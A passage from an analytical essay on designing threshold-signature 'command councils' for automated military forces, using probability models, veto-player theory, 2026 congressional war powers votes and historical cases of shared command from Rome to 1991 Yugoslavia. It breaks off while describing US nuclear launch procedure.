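One remedy is to appoint more holders. If the council grows from seven to nine and the threshold stays at 4, paralysis becomes very unlikely, but wrongful orders pass 0.83% of the time, three times as often as before. Raising the threshold to 5 of 9 works better. That rule passes 0.09% of wrongful orders and blocks 0.09% of needed ones, and both rates are about a third of those for 4 of 7. With two holders missing, it still passes 97.4% of needed orders, compared with 91.9% for 4 of 7. The improvement depends on finding two more people who are as reliable as the first seven and independent of them, so two more members of the president's cabinet would not qualify.

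A country could also give each holder a deputy. The simplest way is to give the deputy a copy of the holder's share, but then a plotter who fails to persuade the holder can try the deputy. If the holder and deputy would each independently approve a wrongful order with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one would is 0.19. With seven such pairs and a threshold of 4, 2.8% of wrongful orders pass, about ten times as many as without deputies.

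A deputy's share should therefore be useless until the holder is missing. Simmons's reserve shares would allow this, because they work only after the deputies receive an extra number. If the council divided that number under the same rule as the command key, any group that could activate a deputy could already approve orders, so it would gain little by activating one. The council would have to activate deputies before it lost too many holders, though. If an attack killed four of seven holders, the remaining three could not sign an order or activate a deputy.

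A falling threshold is meant for that situation. Suppose an order needs a majority of the holders who can be reached. With three of the seven missing, it needs three signatures instead of four, and the share of needed orders that pass rises from 65.6% to 94.8%. Wrongful orders pass 0.37% of the time, not much more often than with a full council and a threshold of four. This is a good trade-off if holders go missing only by accident.

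But a falling threshold also gives a plotter a reason to make holders go missing. Under a fixed threshold, arresting a holder who would refuse doesn't help, because the order still needs the same number of signatures. Under a falling threshold, the arrest can reduce that number. A president with two accomplices on the council of seven is normally one signature short. If they cut off two of the other four holders, three of the remaining five are a majority and the order is valid. A president with one accomplice would have to cut off four. In general, m conspirators among n holders need to make n − 2m + 1 of the others unreachable. Jamming a few telephones for an hour might be enough. A foreign enemy who had bribed two holders could use missiles to cut off the others.

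The machines cannot solve this by checking who is really absent, because they receive no signature whether a holder is dead or refusing to sign. The rule could let holders send a signed message that they are present and refuse, but whoever controls the communications could block it, just as they could block a veto. If an official certifies absences instead, that official can lower the threshold by lying. One proposal for sharing control of nuclear weapons has the same problem with its fallback rule for officials who cannot be reached.

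The FEC has a cautious version of a falling threshold. In 2007 its members amended their internal rules so that fewer than four of them could still approve basic administrative matters by majority vote. According to Garrett, a motion fails if all the votes for it come from one party. That condition appears to have applied for the first time in October 2025, when only two Democrats remained and could not pass even minor motions. The safeguard prevented one party from taking over what was left of the commission, but it also made the paralysis worse.

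A command council could use similar limits. The threshold could have a minimum of three approvals, with at least one from outside the executive branch. A reduced council could be allowed only to defend territory and forces already under attack, and its orders could expire after a few hours and exclude any operation against the country's own government or citizens. A plotter would then gain much less by cutting off the other key holders. But the machines would have to enforce those limits themselves, and a plotter might still be able to stage an attack that made the order look defensive.

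## Can party loyalty turn separate keys into one?

The threshold figures are based on the assumption that each of the seven holders decides independently, but party loyalty could lead several of them to decide the same way. If the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Speaker always want the same thing, a council that needs four signatures will approve any order the president wants.

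### Counting veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a way to count how many separate decisions a political system really requires. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) measures how easily a system can change by its winset, the set of alternatives that can defeat the status quo. When there are several veto players, the winset contains only the alternatives they all prefer to the status quo.

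Suppose a country has no automated battalions on a border and must decide how many to send. The president wants to send eight, the Speaker six and the opposition leader three, and each prefers whichever number is closer to their ideal. The president would therefore accept up to 15 battalions rather than none, the Speaker up to 11 and the opposition leader up to five. If the president and the opposition leader must both agree, they can settle on any number from one to five, a range called the winset. If the opposition leader wanted two instead of three, the winset would shrink to the numbers from one to three. The winset gets smaller as veto players are added or move further apart, and it can disappear. If five battalions were already on the border, the president would want more and the opposition leader fewer, so they could not agree on any change.

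Also requiring the Speaker's agreement makes no difference, because the Speaker would accept any number that both the president and the opposition leader would accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A player adds no constraint if their ideal lies between those of the existing players or matches one of them. He proves that the same holds when several issues are at stake. If the newcomer alone preferred the status quo to some proposal, a straight line halfway between the status quo and the proposal would separate the newcomer's ideal from all the others. The newcomer's ideal therefore could not have been among theirs.

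Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps:

1. List the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires.
2. If the same parties always form the majority inside an institution, replace the institution with those parties.
3. Remove any player that the others absorb.

Under a threshold of 4 of 7, the council starts as one collective player. If the president, secretary, chairman and Speaker always supply the four signatures, those four replace the council as the players. If the other three also share the president's preferences, the president is the only player left.

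French presidents have shifted between going along with the government and acting independently of it, depending on whether they belonged to the parliamentary majority. When they do belong to it, their signature on a government decree makes no difference. When the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A president who needed a key held by a political opponent would likewise look for a way to act without it.

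In Tsebelis's theory of veto players, an absorbed player is harmless, because requiring one more agreement never makes change easier. But on a council with a fixed threshold, a loyal holder gives the president one of the required signatures, which would otherwise have to come from an independent holder. The loyal holder can also lose a key.

Tsebelis does not treat a small winset as good in itself, because people like stability when they like the status quo. A council that can rarely agree would also block needed orders. His basic count leaves out courts, influential ministers and army officers because they are not veto players in every country. Three of the seven holders belong to these groups, so the theory is only a rough guide for them.

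### Branches or parties?

In Federalist 51 (1788), James Madison argued that the Constitution should give the members of each branch the means and the personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. On this view, a Speaker who wants a powerful House will resist a president who takes over its powers, even a president from the Speaker's own party. A council drawn from three branches would then contain three separate interests.

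Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes attacked this account in a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers". In a 2007 lecture, described in NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, Pildes restated their thesis that government is driven mainly by competition between parties, and much less by competition between branches. A legislator of the president's party usually gains when the president succeeds, so Congress checks the president strongly when the other party controls it and weakly when the president's party does.

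The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) acknowledges that many members of Congress defend its powers only against presidents of the other party, but calls this a breakdown of Madison's system. Whether or not it is one, a country could not count on a Speaker from the president's party to refuse to turn a key.

Legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues in *The Merits of Faction* that both accounts miss the divisions inside parties, citing the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and attempts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security. Factions often stop Congress from approving the president's agenda under unified government, but they also make it hard for an opposition majority to limit the president. This defends Madison only in part, because Elinson accepts that ambition motivates politicians but calls it a fiction that ambition will lead them to defend their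 own branch.

Tsebelis also counts the presidency, House and Senate as three veto players even when one party controls them all, because American parties are not perfectly disciplined. The distance between the three changes, and he describes them as close together but not identical in 1993 and 1994, when Democrats controlled all three. The filibuster provides part of the restraint on such a government by letting a minority of senators block most bills. A command council would have nothing similar unless its rule reserved a signature for the opposition.

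Factions would also matter less on a council than they do in Congress. A few dissenters can defeat a bill when their party has a narrow majority, but the House would have only one share on the council, held by the Speaker, whom most of the majority party chose as its leader.

### Four signatures from one party

The earlier probabilities show how much this matters. They stay at 0.1 for a wrongful order and 0.9 for a needed one, but now some holders form a bloc that makes a single decision. If the bloc has b members, the chance that a wrongful order passes is:

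0.1 × P(at least k − b of the others approve) + 0.9 × P(at least k of the others approve)

When the president, secretary, chairman and Speaker sign as a bloc, 10% of wrongful orders pass a threshold of 4, compared with 0.27% when everyone is independent. The judge, the governor and the opposition leader can never affect the result, because the bloc can approve an order alone and the three of them cannot reach the threshold without it. If the Speaker is independent of the bloc, the share of wrongful orders that pass is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴) + 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or 3.4%.

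| Who acts as one | Threshold | Wrongful orders passed | Needed orders passed | Wrongful orders passed if the president wants them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 0.27% | 99.7% | 1.6% |
| Nobody | 5 | 0.018% | 97.4% | 0.13% |
| President, secretary, chairman | 4 | 3.4% | 96.6% | 34% |
| President, secretary, chairman | 5 | 0.5% | 89.7% | 5.2% |
| The same three and the Speaker | 4 | 10% | 90.0% | 100% |
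| The same three and the Speaker | 5 | 2.7% | 89.9% | 27% |

The last column is more relevant to a coup, because the other figures are based on the assumption that the president, like any other holder, refuses nine wrongful orders in ten. That makes no sense if the president is the plotter. The president and three loyal holders can meet a threshold of 4 by themselves, but a threshold of 5 also requires a signature from at least one of the three outsiders.

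A fifth signature is therefore worth much more when holders are loyal to one another, because with a bloc of four it is the first signature from outside the bloc. If wrongful and needed orders are equally common, requiring five signatures instead of four stops 81 wrongful orders for every needed order it blocks. Even if there is only one wrongful order for every hundred needed ones, the change is worthwhile as long as a wrongful order does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as blocking a needed one. With independent holders, that threshold was 900 times as much harm.

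Even partial loyalty weakens the safeguard. If the four act as one on half of all orders and independently on the rest, a threshold of 4 lets through 5.1% of wrongful orders. If they act as one on only a tenth of orders, it lets through 1.2%, still more than four times the rate for independent holders.

The bloc could grow from four members to six if a governor from the president's party and a judge the president had appointed both joined it. Only the opposition leader would then be outside it, and any threshold up to six would pass 10% of wrongful orders. Requiring all seven signatures would reduce that to 1%, but would also block 19% of needed orders. With a bloc this large, who fills the seats matters more than how many signatures the rule requires.

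An election can change the size of the bloc even if the rule stays the same. Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2026, but they will lose their House majority in January 2027, when a Democrat should become Speaker. In the example, the chance that a wrongful order passes under a threshold of 4 then falls from 10% to 3.4%. If the president wants the order, the chance falls from 100% to about one in three. A later election could reverse this, so a country should test its rule against unified government, even if it adopts the rule while power is divided. A president planning a coup could also anticipate the change and act before the new House meets.

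The new Speaker would not be completely independent either, because the Senate's opposition leader belongs to the same party. If those two always decided together, a threshold of 5 would pass 1.1% of wrongful orders instead of 0.5%, because one decision would supply both signatures the president's bloc of three still needs. They might also refuse everything the president wanted. A threshold of 4 would then require all three signatures from the president's bloc and at least one from the judge or the governor, and 89% of needed orders would pass.

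### Does an opposition Congress restrain presidents?

*Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* (Howell and Pevehouse 2005) found that presidents used major force more often when their party was stronger in Congress. It found no such connection for minor uses of force. The paper tested the long-held assumption among scholars of the use of force that Congress hardly mattered, by comparing how often presidents used force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000 with the partisan makeup of Congress. It used several measures and statistical models.

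The result for major force is what Levinson and Pildes would expect. But the result for minor force should concern anyone designing a command key, because a seizure of power may begin with a small deployment. A president can finish a small operation before Congress has time to react, but a command key would require its holders to approve the operation before it began.

The evidence is too weak to show how much an opposition signature would help. Periods of unified and divided government differ in other ways, including how foreign governments behave. A hostile state might provoke a president more, or less, if it expects Congress to object, and that would change how often the president has a reason to use force. Partisan conflict is also mostly about domestic policy, so an opposition majority need not oppose a war. Joanne Gowa found in 1998 that the partisan makeup of government made no difference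 to US involvement in international disputes between 1870 and 1992.

It is also unclear how Congress exerts the influence that Howell and Pevehouse found. One plausible explanation is that a president without Congress's support may avoid a risky military operation because there would be nobody to share the blame if it went badly. Somebody planning to stay in power by force would have less reason to worry about blame.

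### The votes on Venezuela and Iran

Recent votes are more direct evidence of party loyalty in military decisions. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress has authorized the action. Ravert (2026) recounts in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* that Trump ordered strikes in Yemen, on Iranian nuclear sites and on alleged drug boats during 2025, and that attempts in Congress to limit the boat strikes failed. In June 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution on Iran by 47 votes to 53, with one Republican in favor and one Democrat against. In November, it rejected one on Venezuela by 49 to 51, with two Republicans in favor.

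US forces captured Venezuela's president on January 3, 2026, and the war with Iran began on February 28. The table shows how many Republicans voted to restrain the president that year. It draws on Raw Story, Arab News, Majumdar's *US Senate advances measure to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026), ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), Roll Call's *Congress splits on two war powers resolution votes* (2026), Associated Press' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026), CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026) and Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

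| Vote in 2026 | Subject | For and against | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, January | Venezuela | Tie, so it failed | 2 |
| Senate, March | Iran | 47–53 | 1 |
| Senate, May 19 | Iran | 50–47 | 4 |
| Senate, June 23 | Iran | 50–48 | 4 |
| House, July 23 | Iran | 214–208 | 4 |
| House, September 15 | Iran | 220–204 | 7 |
| Senate, September 24 | Iran | 49–50 | 4 |
| Senate, November 19 | Iran | 48–51 | 3 |

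Party predicted these votes very well. In November, 50 of 53 Republican senators (94%) supported the president, even though, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* reports, the war had contributed to their party's heavy losses in the midterm elections weeks before. Only one Democrat, John Fetterman, voted with them.

But a handful of dissenters were enough to change the result when the majorities were narrow. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that on June 23 the Senate adopted a resolution to halt the war that the House had already passed. Both houses had voted for withdrawal before, over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed those joint resolutions. This was the first time they had done so by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The dissenters' success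 supports Elinson's point about factions, but the resolution didn't end the war. It was nonbinding, the White House said it had "no significance", and Senator Tim Kaine later complained that Trump had not complied.

The following day, the Senate voted 47–50 against taking up a separate resolution on Iran that it had advanced 50–47 in May, according to ARLnow's *S.J.Res. 185*. The Associated Press reports that Republican senators changed course after Trump berated them at a closed-door lunch. Absences and the second measure's different legal form may also have played a part. Even so, a president who could pressure several senators into changing their votes might well be able to sway one Speaker.

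Several of the dissenters had little to lose by defying Trump. Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote was decisive in May, had just lost his primary to an opponent Trump backed. Thom Tillis, who first voted to end the war in September, was not running again, and neither was Representative Nancy Mace. Two of the other House Republicans who voted to end the war that month came from Iowa, a battleground state, and may have feared the voters more than the president. But legislators who are free of party pressure may still not check the president consistently. Cassidy was not among the four Republicans who voted for the September resolution, and Tillis did not vote for the one in November.

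Senator Rand Paul is the best evidence that some legislators defend Congress regardless of who is president. In 2013, he spoke for 13 hours to delay Barack Obama's nominee for director of the Central Intelligence Agency, demanding to know whether the president could lawfully kill a US citizen on American soil. In 2026, he repeatedly voted to end a war started by a president of his own party. But the council's rule would give a share to whoever is Speaker, and party leaders rarely rebel against their own party. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, was still defending the president's handling of the war in September.

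These votes took place in public after the fighting had begun, and supporters of withdrawal needed a majority. With a command key, the president would need the signatures before the fighting began. Johnson's record suggests that he would have signed in February, but he might have answered differently if the order had been narrower or the war a different one.

### Shared preferences and collusion

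These roll calls can be explained without a conspiracy, since most Republicans may have thought the war was justified. Kaine called it unconstitutional from the start, while Representative Brian Mast described it as a response to decades of Iranian threats. Each could have voted with his party in good faith, because they would have disagreed about whether the original order was wrongful or needed.

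Collusion means that holders agree to sign before they have considered the order, perhaps in return for money or a post in the new government. They have to communicate, which creates evidence, and any of them can inform on the others, so investigators and criminal penalties can help. Neither works against holders who share a party's aims, since they can reach the same answer without speaking to each other and have broken no law. The country has to address that risk earlier, when it decides how to choose holders. It could limit the number from each party, as the Federal Election Commission does, or set the signature threshold higher than the largest bloc that one party could win. Pressure, by contrast, can produce a signature from somebody who privately disagrees, and it works best on officials whom the president can dismiss.

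Officeholders who agree on a foreign war may not support a coup. Many of the senators who supported the war with Iran would presumably refuse to sign an order to arrest their Democratic colleagues. But a plotter can choose the order's wording and timing, and could present the same deployment as a response to riots. Roll-call votes on Iran cannot show how many keyholders would recognize the deception.

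Key holders from rival parties can also make the same mistake if they all rely on the same briefing. Democrats controlled the Senate in October 2002, yet it authorized the invasion of Iraq by 77 votes to 23 after intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. An opposition key holder who sees only what the president's agencies provide could be misled in the same way, so key holders would also need independent sources of information.

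## What does the history of shared command show?

States have divided command of their armies for more than two thousand years, usually because the people dividing it did not trust one another. The Roman Republic gave its army two commanders, the Dutch Republic sent politicians into the field with its general, and the early Soviet army had party officials countersign officers' orders. Poland-Lithuania let any legislator block the taxes that paid for its army. Yugoslavia's eight-member presidency came closest to a council of keyholders. In all five cases soldiers could still obey an order that lacked the required approval, but machines that check signatures would not. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people who share command behave than of how well a key would work.

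### Two consuls and a dictator

According to tradition, Rome replaced its kings in 509 BC with two consuls who served together for a year. Each could veto the other's acts. When both were with the same army, however, they commanded on alternate days, and the consul in charge could commit the whole army to battle without his colleague's consent. Alternating command turned a system designed to share power into a 1-of-2 threshold, which exposed the army to either man's mistakes.

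In an emergency the Romans could appoint a dictator, who outranked the consuls and normally served for no more than six months. In *The History of Rome*, the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen describes the office as a remedy for "the evils of a divided command in times of danger". In 217 BC, after Hannibal had invaded Italy, the dictator Quintus Fabius avoided battle. His opponents persuaded the people to give the same power to his lieutenant, Marcus Minucius, so Rome divided even its emergency command. Mommsen calls that decision unconstitutional and absurd. The Greek historian Polybius writes in *The Histories* that the dictators stepped down when the Romans elected Lucius Aemilius Paullus and Gaius Terentius Varro as consuls for 216 BC.

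Near Cannae, Paullus thought the ground too flat for a battle against an enemy with stronger cavalry, and Varro disagreed. Polybius calls such a dispute between leaders the most dangerous thing of all. The Roman historian Livy, writing later, says that Hannibal's horsemen chased Roman water carriers almost to the gates of their camp, and that the Romans held back only because Paullus had command that day. The next day Varro gave the signal for battle without consulting him. Hannibal surrounded the Romans and killed tens of thousands of them, including Paullus. Mommsen writes that the Romans had "foolishly retained" the custom of alternating command.

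There are good reasons to doubt this story of a prudent consul and a reckless one. Polybius was a friend of Paullus's grandson, so he may have favored Paullus. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, argues that Livy and Plutarch turned the election into a contest between a lowborn demagogue and a wise aristocrat, and even staged a private conversation in which Fabius and Paullus agree that Varro is a danger. *Livy on the Battle of Cannae (216bc)*, which sets Livy's text beside Polybius's, marks passages where Livy seems to have used a different source. The Senate had also raised eight legions, an unusually large army, which suggests it wanted a battle. If both consuls were willing to fight, Hannibal's skill explains the defeat better than alternating command does.

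Rome kept the consulship for centuries after its defeat at Cannae. The dictatorship, its emergency exception to shared command, did more damage in the end. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar made himself dictator for life in 44 BC. Automated forces could enforce a time limit more strictly than the Senate did if the person with emergency powers could not change the forces' software or clocks.

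### Politicians in Marlborough's camp

The Dutch Republic was a union of seven provinces, and their joint assembly, the States General, had supreme authority over the army. It sent field deputies, usually five or nine of them, to accompany the commander on campaign. How much power the deputies had depended on how powerful the commander was. At the start of the war of 1672, the commander, William of Orange, was 21 and could decide nothing without the deputies' approval. By the end of the year he had become powerful enough to send them home, and he later took them back only to deal with money and supplies.

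After William's death in 1702, the Duke of Marlborough, an English general, took command of the joint English and Dutch army against France. The Dutch hardly knew him, and he had never led a large army, so the States General bound him with twelve articles. He had to plan with the senior Dutch general, and his decisions needed the agreement of both that general and the deputies, so using the Dutch troops in effect required three approvals out of three. He could give orders to Dutch troops only through their own senior officers.

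British historians long blamed the Dutch deputies for keeping Marlborough from fighting battles. George Edmundson called the deputies timid and obstinate, while B. H. Liddell Hart thought the Dutch generals were the greater obstacle. More recent historians judge both groups less harshly. Jamel Ostwald points out that a lost battle near the Dutch border could have led to the occupation of the country, whereas sieges could recover its border fortresses at less risk. Olaf van Nimwegen finds that Marlborough and the Dutch worked together very successfully except in the autumn of 1703 and the second half of 1705.

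In August 1705, Marlborough wanted to attack a French army near Brussels, but the Dutch refused. The most hostile of their generals, the Lord of Slangenburg, lost his post that year, but the States General kept sending deputies, and the Allies won a major victory at Ramillies the following May. Because the 1705 battle never took place, nobody can say whether the refusal prevented a victory or a disaster. A command council would have the same difficulty judging its own refusals.

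Unlike distant officials, the deputies lived with the army, so they could answer within hours, and many of them knew its finances and supplies as well as the generals did. Before the Battle of Blenheim in 1704, the deputy Adolf Hendrik van Rechteren arranged rights of passage, food, fodder and new boots along a march of 450 kilometers. Key holders with that kind of knowledge can judge more than the wording of an order. But closeness to the army can turn a supervisor into a colleague. Another deputy, Sicco van Goslinga, led troops at Oudenarde and at Malplaquet, where the Allies lost about 20,000 men.

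### One deputy's objection

The Sejm, the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, voted the taxes that paid for troops but did not command them. Its members held that because all nobles were equal, a majority had no right to overrule even one of them. From the mid-seventeenth century, a deputy could end the session by calling out "I do not allow." Using this right, the liberum veto, also voided everything the session had already passed, even measures that every deputy had agreed to, because the Sejm treated its acts as a single whole.

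In 1652 Władysław Siciński objected to extending a session of the Sejm, the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, beyond its legal time limit. Histories usually count this as the first use of the liberum veto, and it set a precedent, although he objected only to the extension. In 1669 Adam Olizar broke up a Sejm before it had finished its work, and the Sejm of 1688 ended before its members had chosen a speaker.

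About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto, or about a fifth of all Sejms. The failures became much more frequent toward the end. Eight of 18 sessions passed legislation under Augustus II, who reigned from 1697 to 1733 with an interruption, and only one did so in the next 30 years. Russia and Prussia found that they could stop reforms by bribing deputies, and any deputy would do. (In a chamber of 170, if each member had just a 1% chance of objecting, 82% of sessions would fail.)

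The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, an often armed association that made decisions by majority. In the eighteenth century the Sejm itself sometimes met as a confederation so that the veto would not apply. One such Sejm adopted the constitution of May 3, 1791, which abolished the veto. Two years later another, meeting at Grodno under pressure from Russia and Prussia, ratified the Second Partition, in which those two countries took much of what was left of Poland-Lithuania. Majority voting removed the need to bribe a single objector, but it did not protect the members from foreign troops.

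Many historians regard the veto as a major cause of the country's collapse, though it was not the only one. Of the 53 failed Sejms, 21 failed for other reasons. Wars had devastated the country in the middle of the seventeenth century, before the veto became routine. A different voting rule in the Sejm would not have stopped Jerzy Lubomirski, a rebellious noble, from defeating the king's army in 1666 and forcing the king to abandon his planned reforms. The last two partitions came after the 1791 constitution had abolished the veto. The veto's clearest effect was to make foreign interference easier. It also restrained kings, and the political scientist Dalibor Roháč credits it with helping to preserve limited government and religious tolerance while much of Europe had neither.

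### The commissar's signature

In 1918 the new Red Army depended on thousands of officers who had served the tsar. The Bolsheviks feared these officers would change sides, so they paired commanders with commissars, party officials who had to countersign orders. Under rules issued that April, a commissar who thought an order militarily unwise was supposed to let it through and report the disagreement to his superiors. He could stop it only if he had good reason to believe its motive was counterrevolutionary.

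During the Russian civil war, a Bolshevik commander's orders needed a commissar's signature as well as his own. The commissar left tactics to the commander. A judge on a command council would have a similar task, deciding whether an order was lawful and leaving tactics to others. The Bolsheviks won the war under this system, so the second signature did not make their army unusable. It helped that the commissar worked beside the commander and could sign at once.

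The Soviet leadership then changed its mind repeatedly about shared command. It moved toward single command from the mid-1920s, as it trained its own officers. It brought commissars back in 1937, while Stalin was purging the officer corps, and withdrew their power over orders in August 1940, after a war against Finland in which it suffered heavy losses. It restored that power in July 1941, weeks after Germany invaded, and ended it for good in October 1942. Broadly, the regime required a second signature on orders when it doubted its officers' loyalty, and dropped the requirement when it needed their skill more.

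A Soviet defeat in 1942 helps to explain the final change. Stalin had sent Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief political officer, to supervise the forces in Crimea, where he constantly interfered with their commander, Dmitri Kozlov. In May a German attack destroyed those forces in less than two weeks, and Stalin demoted both men. The Germans might have won anyway, but confusion over who was in charge hurt the defense.

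Commissars gave no protection against Stalin, who could dismiss or arrest either signer. Mekhlis's last two predecessors were Yan Gamarnik, who killed himself in 1937 to avoid arrest, and Pyotr Smirnov, who was arrested in 1938 and later executed. In Tsebelis's terms, Stalin had absorbed both signers, so an order with two signatures had only one veto player behind it. A president who could dismiss both the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have a milder form of the same advantage.

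### Five votes in Belgrade

In 1991, an eight-member presidency commanded the Yugoslav People's Army. Six members represented the republics, and the other two represented Kosovo and Vojvodina, provinces within Serbia. Ordinary decisions needed five votes, and some others needed six. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, could usually count on the members from Serbia, Montenegro and the two provinces, so his bloc was one vote short of a majority.

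The presidency could make decisions. In January it voted six to two to order illegal armed groups to hand in their weapons. Later that month the army asked for authority to disarm Croatian forces, but the proposal failed because only the bloc of four supported it.

The presidency's chairman, Borisav Jović of Serbia, sometimes deployed the army before getting the other members' votes. When violence broke out in the Croatian town of Pakrac in early March, he sent in the army without convening the presidency, noting in his diary that it was a Sunday. His colleagues later affirmed the decision. On March 9, demonstrators against Milošević filled the center of Belgrade. According to diary entries quoted by the Serbian website Peščanik, Jović ordered troops onto the streets and planned for the presidency to approve a formal request the next day.

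In *Escape from Hell*, Slovenia's member, Janez Drnovšek, recalls that someone from the presidency telephoned him during dinner to ask for his vote. He refused and warned Croatia's member, Stipe Mesić, who also refused. But Jović's diary lists these two as the only members he could not reach. A key would have settled whether they had been asked and would have kept the troops in barracks until the fifth signature arrived, though perhaps not for long, because Drnovšek says all the others voted in favor.

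Three days later, Jović summoned the presidency to a meeting with the generals at two hours' notice. A bus was to take the members to a military command post. Drnovšek feared a coup, so he stayed in Slovenia and voted against the army's proposals from there. The defense minister, General Veljko Kadijević, asked the presidency to declare a nationwide state of emergency and mobilize some units. He failed to get a majority, and the presidency met again on March 14 and 15 to consider a revised proposal. Jović suggested an ultimatum that would take effect after two days. The final vote was five to three against the army.

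The fifth vote against came from Kosovo's member, Riza Sapunxhiu, who belonged to Milošević's bloc. He voted no even though he was receiving telephone threats and both his sons were serving in the army. Bosnia's member, Bogić Bogićević, a Serb, also voted against, although callers had threatened to kill his family. According to Drnovšek, the army filmed the sessions, and Belgrade Television later showed the footage under the title "Who Betrayed Yugoslavia?" Outsiders knew less at the time. Roanoke Times' *Yugoslavian Leader Resigns* (1991) could cite only "one account" that five members had opposed the emergency.

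The army and its opponents disagreed about whether the order was wrongful. The army said it needed emergency powers to prevent a civil war, and its opponents replied that using them would start one. The presidency refused, and war still came that summer. But Jović's diary makes the refusal easier to defend, because it records that between the votes Kadijević told Jović and Milošević that the army was going to stage a coup, and that Jović offered to resign to clear the way.

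Jović resigned on the evening of March 15, and the members from Montenegro and Vojvodina followed. The Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Yugoslav Republics Go on War Footing Amid Crisis* that the constitution was vague about succession and that his departure appeared to leave the army's chief of staff in command. The five remaining members could hold a session only if all of them attended, so Drnovšek flew back to Belgrade. They heard nothing from the high command for three days, according to the Los Angeles Times. On March 17, the generals told Milošević and Jović that they would not stage a coup without the presidency's authorization.

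The missing votes probably mattered, since the generals had tanks but still wanted legal cover. They also had other reasons to hold back. Western diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that intervention could set off revolts in Slovenia and Croatia and mass defections among the army's multiethnic soldiers. Drnovšek suspected that American pressure and Kadijević's indecision also played a part. Automated forces would not have defected, so the generals would have had one less reason to hold back, and more would have depended on the vote.

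Milošević's side then changed the presidency's membership. Serbia's assembly rejected Jović's resignation and replaced Sapunxhiu with Sejdo Bajramović, who voted as Serbia wanted. This restored the bloc of four and split the presidency evenly. Mesić was due to become chairman in May, but Serbia and its two provinces voted against him and Montenegro abstained, leaving him one vote short of the five he needed, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The post stayed empty until July 1, when the army was already fighting in Slovenia.

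On October 3, the bloc of four declared an immediate danger of war and announced that decisions would now need only a majority of the members present. The other four members were no longer attending, and the army accepted the new rule. Because each absence now lowered the number of votes required, the bloc, with four of the eight votes, needed only one other member to be absent to have a majority.

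Machines that required five signatures would have rejected the bloc's orders unless the generals could install a new public key, which they might well have done. In July 1990 Kadijević had told Jović that the army would follow a group of members who lacked the required majority. A key would not have saved Sapunxhiu's seat either. If the machines accepted whomever Serbia's assembly appointed, Bajramović would have received a valid share.

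### Speed, bribes and emergency exits

| Case | Whose approval | Speed | How others got around the holders | Emergency exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Either consul in the field, on his day | Immediate | Waiting for the next day | Dictator, normally for six months |
| Dutch Republic | Marlborough, the Dutch general and the deputies | Hours, in camp | William sent the deputies home | None in the articles |
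| Poland-Lithuania | Every deputy | Weeks | Foreign bribes | Confederation, by majority |
| Soviet army | Commander and commissar | Immediate, at the same headquarters | Stalin could arrest both | Return to single command |
| Yugoslavia | Five of eight members | Minutes by telephone, four days for the emergency request | Threats and replacement | Majority of those present |

The number of holders explains little about how shared command worked. The two Soviet signers were less independent than the eight Yugoslav ones, and the Dutch deputies worked well in most years even though their decisions had to be unanimous. Speed depended more on where the holders were and whether they agreed. Telephone votes were fast, but they left two members of the same council with incompatible records of who had been asked.

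A foreign power could block a reform in Poland-Lithuania by bribing one deputy, while blocking an order in Yugoslavia took four members of the presidency. The Yugoslav rule gave less protection against someone who wanted to pass an order, because Milošević needed only one more vote and his side could threaten or replace members who refused.

Provisions for suspending shared command in an emergency have the worst record. Caesar used the dictatorship to end shared rule, a confederated Sejm approved the loss of much of the country's territory, and the Yugoslav bloc used the threat of war to justify commanding alone. In each case, the people who gained from the exception could decide how long it lasted or whether the conditions for it had been met. This is a strong reason to require approval from someone outside that group, even in an emergency.

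Five cases cannot show how often shared command fails, and these five are famous partly because they ended badly. Alexander Hamilton cited Rome's troubles when he argued for a single executive, but Roman consuls held office together for centuries, and few people remember the years in which they cooperated. Records also rarely show the wrongful orders that nobody proposed because a colleague would have refused them. Single commanders have had disasters too. Napoleon needed no one's countersignature to invade Russia in 1812, and he lost most of his army of about half a million men. A fair test would compare many armies under shared and single command in similar wars, and would also include the uneventful years.

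## What do proposals to end sole presidential control of nuclear weapons teach?

For more than fifty years, critics of sole presidential control of nuclear weapons have proposed rules requiring a president to get someone else's consent. Senator William Fulbright proposed one in 1972, and none has become law. The war with Iran revived the argument. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned that the war had increased the risk of a president using nuclear weapons unwisely. These proposals are the closest precedent for a command council, because their drafters had to decide which officials would approve an order and what would happen if nobody could reach them.

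### How a president orders a launch

Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes the US procedure:

1. The president confers with advisers over a secure line, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options. A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase of war plans.
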